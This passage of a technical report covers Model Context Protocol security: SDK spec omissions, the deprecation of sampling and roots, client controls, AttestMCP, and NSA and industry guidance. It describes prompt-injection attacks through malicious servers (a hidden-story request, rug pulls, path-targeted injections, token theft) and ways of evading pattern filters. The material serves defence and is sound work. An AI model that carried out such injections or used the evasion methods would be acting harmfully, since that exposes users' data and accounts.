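Checking every rule in every SDK cost about $542 in model fees. The tool found 1,270 omissions. For each SDK, three experts reviewed 20 rules that the tool had flagged as missing and 20 that it had passed, to measure its accuracy.

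| SDK | Rules flagged as missing | Share of 275 | False alarms in 20 flagged rules | Missed omissions in 20 passed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 80 | 29% | 2 | 2 |
| TypeScript | 82 | 30% | 5 | 3 |
| Python | 93 | 34% | 7 | 1 |
| C# | 98 | 36% | 3 | 2 |
| Java | 106 | 39% | 2 | 2 |
| Rust | 116 | 42% | 2 | 1 |
| Kotlin | 147 | 53% | 2 | 3 |
| Ruby | 167 | 61% | 2 | 2 |
| Swift | 170 | 62% | 0 | 6 |
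| PHP | 211 | 77% | 3 | 5 |

The PHP figure is uncertain, because the paper's table gives 211 and its text gives 202.

On average, 14% of the flagged rules were false alarms, and 13.5% of the passed rules were missing. Applying each SDK's error rates to its own counts suggests that about 1,100 of the 1,270 flagged omissions were real and that the tool missed about 180 others. The total is therefore roughly right, but 20 rules per group is too few to estimate the error rate of any one SDK precisely.

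Across the ten SDKs, the tool flagged 275 of 590 checks on unconditional rules (47%) and 995 of 2,160 checks on all the others (46%). Yang, Bai and Lu blame the gaps mainly on the specification's many optional rules, which SDK developers feel free to skip, but in that case the second share should be clearly higher. Limited time, or rules that an SDK can't carry out by itself, may explain the gaps better.

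The study covers SDKs, not the hosts built on them, so the results don't show how many hosts let users review sampling prompts or how many highlight the domain in a link. The results also predate URL mode, tools in sampling requests and the July 2026 revision.

### 1,265 potential risks

The third step, meant to separate dangerous gaps from harmless ones, classed 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions (99.6%) as exploitable. Almost any rule in a communication protocol limits what a message contains or when someone may send it, so almost any omission meets the test. The researchers didn't measure how often this step was wrong.

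In the study, even a minor omission can count as a failure to follow the specification. For example, the specification recommends that developers be able to configure how often a client or server sends a ping, but the Python SDK had no such setting. The study lists this as a possible way to overload the other side. However, a malicious server can send pings as often as its operator wants, regardless of the SDK's settings, and the Python maintainers gave the report a low priority.

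The researchers submitted 26 reports, of which maintainers acknowledged 20:

| Sent to | Reports | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's private security channel | 3 | 3 |
| Python SDK | 20 | 15 |
| Go SDK | 2 | 1 |
| TypeScript SDK | 1 | 1 |

The Python maintainers accepted 15 reports, giving five of them a high priority, and marked the other five as duplicates of planned work on compliance testing. Because the Python reports were public, the researchers left out how an attacker might use each gap. The maintainers therefore agreed that the SDK didn't follow certain rules, but not necessarily that anyone could exploit this. The paper calls the 26 reports a random sample, but 20 of them concern the Python SDK, so the acceptance rate can't be generalized to all 1,265 findings.

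At least one of the high-priority reports describes a serious problem. A client MUST NOT send a server an access token that another server's login system issued, but the Python SDK checked only that a token existed and had not expired. The SDK could therefore send one server's token to another server, whose operator might then use it to access the user's account. An SDK that follows the rule protects the user even if the server is malicious, because the client does the checking.

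### What would a change notification protect?

The study's leading example is the notice that a server SHOULD send when its list of tools changes. The TypeScript SDK sends it automatically. The Python SDK has a function for sending it but doesn't call that function when a developer adds a tool. According to Yang, Bai and Lu, a malicious server built with the Python SDK can therefore put an attack into a tool description without alerting the client.

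Fixing the omission would not stop this attack, because a malicious server can withhold the notice no matter which SDK it uses.

If the server did send the notice, the client would normally just fetch the new list, which could give the model the malicious description sooner. The client could also detect the change without a notice by comparing the new list with the approved one, although the researchers state that it can't.

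Following the rules mainly helps clients of honest servers. For example, if a travel company replaces its booking tool, promptly notifying clients keeps the model from calling the old one.

If every honest server announced its changes, a client could also treat an unannounced change as a warning sign. But as long as a popular SDK omits the notice by default, many honest servers will look suspicious. MCP's security team accepted the report but described the notice only as a best practice for servers.

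### Why the project deprecated sampling, roots and logging

Sampling, roots and logging became deprecated in the July 2026 revision through SEP-2577. In that proposal, Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that these features cost developers more work than they were worth:

| Feature | Reasons for deprecating it | Suggested replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Few clients support it, and approval, model choice and tool loops are hard to implement | The server calls a model provider directly |
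| Roots | Few clients and servers use it, and servers don't have to respect the folders | Tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration |
| Logging | Mature logging systems already exist | stderr for local servers, or OpenTelemetry, a standard for monitoring software |

Low adoption can't be the whole explanation. The project kept elicitation, although its May list showed 16 clients supporting it, one fewer than sampling. But elicitation is seven months newer, and several of the largest coding tools support it. It is also harder to replace, because without it a server has no standard way to ask the user a question during a call.

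Evidence on adoption is thin. SEP-2596, which sets the Model Context Protocol's general rules for retiring features, states that the project collects no shared usage data and has to rely on SDK maintainers' judgement.

Van Gent considered turning the three features into optional extensions. Existing SDKs would then have had to treat the features as absent unless both the client and the server opted in, and to do so for several protocol revisions at once. According to the proposal, this would have been complex and error-prone.

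The proposal presents security as an added benefit. Van Gent calls sampling the most sensitive of the three features because attackers can use it for prompt injection and data theft, and says that roots expose information about the user's files.

### What roots reveal

A server that requests roots receives folder addresses, not the files inside them. An example in the Model Context Protocol documentation is file:///Users/agent/archive/2023-trips. This address contains the user's account name on the computer and suggests what the folder holds. A real address might include the name of a client, an employer or an unannounced project.

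Roots help an attacker more when the server is remote, because a local server can usually list the folders itself. A remote flight-search server, for example, could use the exact path in a prompt injection to get the model to open a certain file with another server's tools. Knowing the path doesn't bypass any permission, but it saves the attacker from guessing.

Under the older revisions, a client could also notify the server whenever the list of roots changed. A server that requested the new list each time could track which projects the user opened during the day. According to noze's *MCP 2026-07-28*, the July 2026 revision removed this notification. The final release therefore went further than Van Gent's proposal, in which he had promised that deprecation would leave all messages unchanged.

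Users may not notice a roots request. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted by modelcontextprotocol.info, Claude Code answers elicitation requests only in interactive terminal sessions but answers roots requests everywhere. It responds to a roots request with the path of the folder in which the session started, so an unattended agent can disclose this path.

The suggested replacements reduce the exposure to different degrees. If the user enters a folder in the server's configuration, the server receives only the path the user deliberately chose. A tool parameter is less reliable, because the model usually fills it in. A malicious server can use a tool description to request the project folder, and the model may supply the same path that roots would have revealed. The user can catch this only if the host shows the tool call before sending it.

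The Agentic AI Foundation expects switching to require modest updates for most servers that only look things up, but it advises developers of servers that rely on roots to plan a broader review.

### Is a direct call to a model provider safer?

Suppose the flight-search server wants a model to choose the best of 40 flights. Without sampling, it can send its prompt directly to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic with an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The security effect depends on whose key it uses:

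| | Sampling | Server's own key | Key supplied by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | User | Server's operator | User |
| Who chooses the provider? | Client | Server | User or server |
| Can the client show, edit or block the prompt? | Yes | No | No |
| Can the server request context from other servers? | Yes, if the client allows it | No | No |

A malicious server that uses its own key can no longer get free completions from its users, put their model accounts at risk, or use includeContext to ask for data from other servers. These are the attacks that depend most on sampling. The server can still put a prompt injection into an ordinary tool result, so Van Gent's argument is weaker for that risk.

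When a server calls a model provider directly instead of using sampling, the main drawback for the user is less control over the data. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes sampling as putting the client "in complete control of user permissions and security measures". The client can choose a provider that the user's employer has approved, or a model on the user's own computer. For example, oterm, one of the sampling clients on the project's list, works with local models, so a server's prompt can stay on the machine. Without sampling, the server may send the same flight details, or a company's source code, to a provider the user has never heard of.

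Sampling never guaranteed this control, because the protocol doesn't limit what a server does with tool inputs. Even when a client supports sampling, a malicious server can forward the data it receives to anyone. Retiring sampling therefore removes a useful privacy option for users of honest servers, but improves security by limiting malicious ones. The loss could outweigh the gain for a company that carefully reviews each server it installs, while the gain probably matters more for someone who installs unknown servers from a public directory.

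The benefit shrinks if the server asks the user for an API key. Free, open-source servers are likely to do this because their authors have no income to pay for completions. A malicious server that has the key can use the user's quota again, with fewer safeguards than before. It can make as many requests as the account allows, even when the user isn't running the host, and the client can't see or stop them. Van Gent overlooks this case when claiming that deprecation introduces no new security concerns. Users can limit the damage with a separate key that has a low spending cap.

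Many servers may not need a second model call. The flight-search server could return all 40 flights with their prices and times, and the user's main model could choose one in the conversation. This uses some of the user's tokens, but it requires no API key and doesn't send the data to another provider.

### How long the features will remain available

Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) lists the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027 as the earliest that can remove sampling, roots and logging. The project now plans two releases a year, and a November 2026 post on its blog scheduled the next two for 30 March and 28 September 2027. If the schedule holds, the September release is the first that could remove the features.

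Under Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, the core maintainers decide when to remove a deprecated feature, and they may keep it for much longer than twelve months. A new proposal could also restore it. The maintainers can shorten the wait before removal to 90 days if the feature has a published vulnerability or attackers are already exploiting it, and no other fix exists.

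Removing deprecated features can be slow. The project deprecated an older transport for remote servers in March 2025, but it was still on the list in late November 2026, when the Model Context Protocol registry recorded no removals under the new policy.

After a feature is removed, a client and server can keep using it if they agree on an older revision. Van Gent assumed that each revision would be supported for one year, which would keep sampling and roots available under the March 2027 revision until the end of March 2028. But SEP-2596 left open how long SDKs must support a revision, and the adopted policy lets each SDK's maintainers decide when to drop a removed feature, so there is no fixed date after which a server can no longer send a sampling or roots request.

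Until then, the policy requires the best-supported SDKs to mark the features as deprecated in their code and recommends a warning when a program uses them. These warnings reach developers, but users of an existing host may never see one. Some large companies want to drop old revisions. At a maintainers' meeting in March 2026, according to SEP-2596, they called indefinite support for them "corrosive tech debt".

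## How should a client handle a server's requests?

A client can refuse any request from a server, though the tool call that needed it will usually fail. Much of the risk to users therefore depends on the choices the host's developer makes. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe the host as the last point where software can check the model's decision before a tool runs. They also found that existing defences mostly protect tools and leave the host comparatively exposed.

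### Which features, and for which servers?

A client should declare only the features its users need. The Model Context Protocol specification now says new implementations SHOULD NOT adopt sampling. If a tool on a Python server needs a completion and the client hasn't declared sampling, the SDK ends the call with an error instead of sending the request, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. The server's other tools still work.

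Developers can easily declare more than they intended. In the Python SDK, registering a function to handle a feature also declares that feature. Model Context Protocol's *Client callbacks* shows that one function for elicitation declares support for both forms and web addresses, so a developer who planned only for forms will receive links too. An example in *Server-initiated requests*, part of Model Context Protocol's PHP documentation, declares sampling with tools and the deprecated option for adding context from servers. A developer who copies it invites requests for that context, although the client's code still decides what to add.

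A host that needs sampling should offer it only to servers it trusts. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) recommends that companies keep a list of approved servers, with a documented security review for each. The coalition is an industry group whose contributors include Anthropic, Google and IBM staff.

People who install servers on their own get less protection. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% included instructions to run code directly from GitHub without checking its integrity. A host can reduce the risk by leaving sampling off for each new server until the user turns it on.

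### Does the request belong to a call?

The July 2026 revision already ties each request to a call. On older revisions, the client should refuse any request that arrives when no call is in progress.

The client should also check whether the request makes sense for the tool being called. A host could let a code summariser request completions but refuse them from a tool that looks up the weather. The host can also limit how often a server asks during one call. The Model Context Protocol documentation for TypeScript shows how to lower the default limit from ten rounds to three, or turn off automatic answers so that the host's code handles every round.

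### What should the user see?

When a server requests a completion, the dialog should show which server sent the request, which tool the user or model called, what text the server wrote, and how long the answer may be. Long prompts are the hardest part to review. If the host sent the user's file to the server as part of the call, the client still has a copy, so it can hide the part of the prompt that matches the file and show only what the server added. This doesn't work if the server fetched the data itself, because the client has nothing to compare the prompt with.

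Asking for approval of every request would train people to click "Allow". The Coalition for Secure AI lists this approval fatigue as a threat and advises against relying on the user alone. It is better to ask when a server first requests a completion and again when the server's instructions change. The client should also enforce limits that apply even if the user approves without reading.

Changes need a new approval because a server can turn harmful after it is approved, an attack called a rug pull. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes a rug pull demonstrated against WhatsApp users. The malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use.

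### What should the client remove or limit?

The client should run each completion in a separate context, which means a new call to the model that contains nothing from the user's chat. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes sampling this way, but the host has to implement it:

- **Content:** The prompt contains only what the server sent, without the user's chat history, files or data from other servers. The client ignores any request to add context.
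- **Label:** The client writes its own system prompt, which names the server and tells the model that the text came from it. A label may help the model resist some injections, but it can't guarantee this.
- **Tools:** The model can't use any of the host's tools. If the host accepts tools defined by the server, it limits the number of steps.
- **Amount:** The client limits the length of the prompt and the answer, and the number of requests per call and per day.

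The Model Context Protocol specification recommends rate limits and limits on tool loops but gives no numbers. Clients must respect the server's maxTokens value, but that value is a maximum, so a client can apparently set a lower limit without breaking that rule.

A separate context protects private data more reliably than a warning to the model does, because the model can't reveal an email that isn't in its prompt, however persuasive an injection is.

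### What may go back?

The server receives the whole completion, so the client should assume that the server's operator can read and keep it. If the host added private information to the prompt, it should check the completion for that information before replying to the server.

Error messages can also reveal information. Under the November 2025 revision, the PHP SDK forwards an error message to the server only if the developer raises it with a special exception. Otherwise, it sends a generic message. The Model Context Protocol documentation says that under the July 2026 revision, the error stays with the client.

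The host should treat the tool result that follows as untrusted, even if the user's own model wrote some of it. It can label the result as data from the server and require approval for any risky action afterward.

### A policy for a code summariser

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a 3,000-token file. An honest server adds a 40-token instruction and requests an answer of up to 256 tokens, the limit in an example summariser from the Model Context Protocol documentation for C#. A malicious server copies Unit 42's hidden-story attack. It adds a further 40-token instruction requesting the story and raises the answer limit to 1,600 tokens so that the summary and the story both fit. The host applies the policy below, whose limits are illustrative.

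| Rule | Honest summariser | Malicious summariser |
|---|---|---|
| The request belongs to a summary call | Passes | Passes |
| The prompt has at most 10,000 tokens | Passes with 3,040 | Passes with 3,080 |
| The user approves any new text around the file | The user approves 40 tokens once | The user sees 80 tokens, including the request for a story |
| The answer has at most 300 tokens | Passes with 256 | Fails with 1,600 |
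| The server gets one completion per call and 20 per day | Passes | Passes |
| The model gets no chat history, host tools or added context | The server needs none | The server can't reach any |

A client with a token limit rejects the malicious request for its length, even if the user approves the text without reading it. An attacker who knew the limit could ask for 300 tokens and use half for a summary and half for other work. At 20 requests a day, the attacker would steal 3,000 tokens, worth 3 cents at $10 per million. Without the limit, a server that requested 50 stories of 1,000 words in each of 20 calls could take about 1.33 million tokens, worth $13.33.

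The prompt limit affects the user's bill more than the answer limit does. Twenty prompts of 10,000 tokens each would cost 40 cents at an assumed $2 per million input tokens, while twenty answers of 300 tokens each would cost 6 cents. A server could use the model to sort stolen documents by sending long prompts and accepting one-word answers. Comparing the prompts with the user's file would reveal the extra documents.

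One of Unit 42's other two attacks is an instruction to talk like a pirate, which is short enough to pass every numerical limit. If the user misses it in the dialog, it can enter the main conversation through the tool result, but the host would still ask for approval before any risky action that followed. The other attack, an unrequested file write, can't happen during the sampling call because the model has no tools there. If the main model tries to write the file later, the host asks for approval.

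The comparison works best when an attacker takes over an honest server, because the instruction changes after the user has approved it. If the server was malicious from the start, the user has to notice the problem at the first request. If a stranger hid an instruction in a comment inside the file, the comparison won't detect it, because the file matches the client's copy. The separate context still limits what the hidden instruction can reach.

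The policy also causes problems for legitimate servers. A request to summarize a very long file would fail, and if a developer improved the summary instruction, every user would see a new approval dialog.

### Controls for the other features

The same decisions apply to the other features, though the controls differ:

| Feature | When to accept it | What to show | What to remove or limit | How to treat the result |
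|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | During a call that plausibly needs an answer | Server's name, its reason for asking and all default answers | Clickable links, control codes and repeated questions | Send only answers the user has confirmed |
| Web address | During a call that plausibly needs a web page | Server's name and full address, with the domain highlighted | Any loading of the page before consent | Report only whether the user agreed to open it |
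| Prompt template | When the user picks it | The finished text | Invisible characters and fields that ask for secrets | Label it as the server's text |
| Resource | When the user or a host rule selects it | Its source and any changes since the last read | Size, and addresses on the user's private network | Treat it as data, not instructions |
| Icon | When the user has added the server | An ordinary image | Scripts | Keep it out of the model's context |
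| App | After the host has reviewed the page | A border and the server's name | Undeclared domains and unapproved tool calls | Label its messages as the app's, not the user's |

SDK examples don't always include these controls. The PHP example for web addresses prints the link and, without asking the user, reports that they accepted. It also prints the server's message without removing control codes, which can disguise a link in some terminals.

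### Why pattern filters miss attacks

Unit 42 recommends scanning both the server's prompt and the model's answer. In the prompt, the filter looks for:

- markers that some chat formats use to introduce instructions
- labels that imitate a system prompt
- attempts to give the model a new role
- text hidden with invisible characters or Base64 encoding.

Unit 42 suggests that a client look for unexpected tool calls, instructions about future requests and references to malicious websites in the answer to a server's request. It also suggests flagging unusual token use and frequent requests.

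An attacker can avoid filters that look for certain wording by rephrasing the instruction. The hidden-story attack needs only an ordinary sentence asking for a story after the summary, with no special marker, new role or encoding. If a filter blocks phrases about future requests, an attacker can describe the instruction as the user's usual preference or write it in another language. Unit 42 doesn't report how many attacks its patterns catch, or whether they would have stopped its own three attacks.

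Filters also flag harmless text. Source code often contains Base64 data, and the code of a chat program may include the markers a filter looks for. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 60% of the malicious requests but flags 2% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 requests, it would catch 60 attacks and raise 1,998 false alarms. A person reviewing the alerts would see about 33 false alarms for every real attack and might soon stop reading the alerts carefully.

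Checks that don't depend on a request's wording are more reliable than those that do. For example, an attacker can't get a 1,600-token request past a 300-token limit by rewording it. Making invisible characters visible also helps, because the user can then see everything the model reads. Deleting all of them could damage legitimate text, since some emoji and languages such as Persian use them.

### AttestMCP

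AttestMCP is an extension that Maloyan and Namiot proposed to add identity checks and consent to MCP. It has four main parts:

1. **Signed capabilities.** A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for identities, signs a list of the features a server may use. Companies such as Anthropic and Cursor would each run an authority for their own platforms.
2. **Authenticated messages.** Each message carries a code computed with a secret key, along with a timestamp and a random number. The client rejects a message if the code is wrong, the number has appeared before or the message is more than 30 seconds old.
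3. **Origin labels.** A sampling request states which server wrote it.
4. **Consent between servers.** The user must agree before data from one server goes to another.

A list of signed capabilities could show a reviewer in advance that a server is meant to use sampling. MCP's capability declarations don't show this. During a transition to certificates, clients could accept servers without them after a warning, ask the user about each server, or reject them all.

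When the researchers repeated their experiments with AttestMCP added to their test client, the overall attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%, and the rate for sampling fell from 67.2% to 11.3%. They assumed that users read the consent dialogs carefully, and they didn't try to design attacks that bypass AttestMCP. They also didn't test its parts separately, so the results don't show how much the certificates contributed.

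A separate experiment on the flow of data between servers suggests that consent may explain part of the fall:

| Rule for data between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| Ask the user | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Block it | 8.7% | 61.8% |

AttestMCP is supposed to ask the user by default, but its reported success rate for attacks between servers is 8.7%, the same as for blocking everything. The paper doesn't explain why the two rates match. If the main test also blocked all data between servers, the security gain would come with a large loss of useful work. The 12.4% rate may therefore be too optimistic for the default setting.

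The delay is a much smaller concern. AttestMCP adds a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message when the client has to check a new certificate, and 2.4 milliseconds once it has stored the result. The median times for the listed steps add up to 4.6 and 0.7 milliseconds, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Even 8.3 milliseconds is small compared with the 500 to 2,000 milliseconds the paper gives for a typical model response.

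A valid signature proves who sent a request, but not that the request is harmless. A certified summariser can still request a hidden story. An attacker who takes over a server can use its key until an authority withdraws the certificate, and the proposal's target for emergency withdrawals is four hours. If someone plants an instruction in a file that an honest server reads, the server will authenticate it along with the rest of its message. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that certified servers can send malicious content, and attribute most of the remaining 12.4% to injections in content that servers retrieve legitimately.

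The origin label adds little information, because a client already knows which server it is connected to. Its main benefit would be to make hosts use that information. A host can show the server's name today without certificates or a change to the protocol.

### Official and industry advice

The Coalition for Secure AI approved its paper on 8 January 2026, and the NSA (2026) released its guidance on 20 May. Both predate the July 2026 revision, which the SDK documentation covers.

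| Topic | Coalition for Secure AI | NSA | SDK documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol revision | June and November 2025 | Cites November 2025 | November 2025 and July 2026 |
| Sampling | A route for prompt injection | Not mentioned by name | How to answer requests, with a deprecation notice |
| Elicitation | Untrusted input, but useful for confirming risky actions | Not mentioned by name | How to answer forms and links |
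| User approval | Keep it on, but don't rely on it alone | Warns that trusted servers can change without new approval | Mostly left to the host's developer |
| Limits | Warns about excessive model use and costs | Length checks and rate limits | A limit on rounds, but no spending limit |
| Signatures | For server code and, where possible, resources | For sensitive messages, with expiry times | Protection for requestState only |

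The Coalition and the NSA agree on the main points, which are to treat what servers return as untrusted, give servers as little access as possible, run them in sandboxes, and log tool calls with their inputs. Their agreement is not fully independent, because the NSA cites the Coalition's work as well as the AttestMCP paper.

The Coalition's advice is more directly useful to client developers because it names prompts, resources and elicitation requests among the content that needs checking. The NSA gives more general advice, such as placing components in separate trust zones, and a developer would have to work out how that applies to a sampling request.

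The SDK documentation explains how to implement the exchange but often leaves out the safeguards. The Model Context Protocol documentation for Ruby says that clients "can" add user approval for sampling, which is weaker than the specification's SHOULD. The TypeScript example prints the server's prompt to a log and returns a fixed answer. These examples are meant to be short, but a developer relying only on them would miss most of what the Coalition and the NSA recommend.

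Some of the earlier advice is now out of date. In the GitHub issue *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*, imolloy lists the sections of the Coalition's paper that need revision, including those on sessions, server requests, sampling and roots, and calls for new guidance on MCP Apps and caching. The NSA's warning that MCP often expects servers to query clients fits the protocol's older revisions better.

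The NSA also warns that MCP doesn't ensure that repeating an operation is harmless. This warning has become more relevant because the July 2026 pattern, as TinyFish notes in a newsletter, relies on repeating calls. A client can reduce the risk by not automatically resending a payment call after a lost connection.

The Coalition's issue leaves open whether to update the sampling advice or remove it. Removing it now would be premature because clients that support older revisions may receive sampling requests for years.
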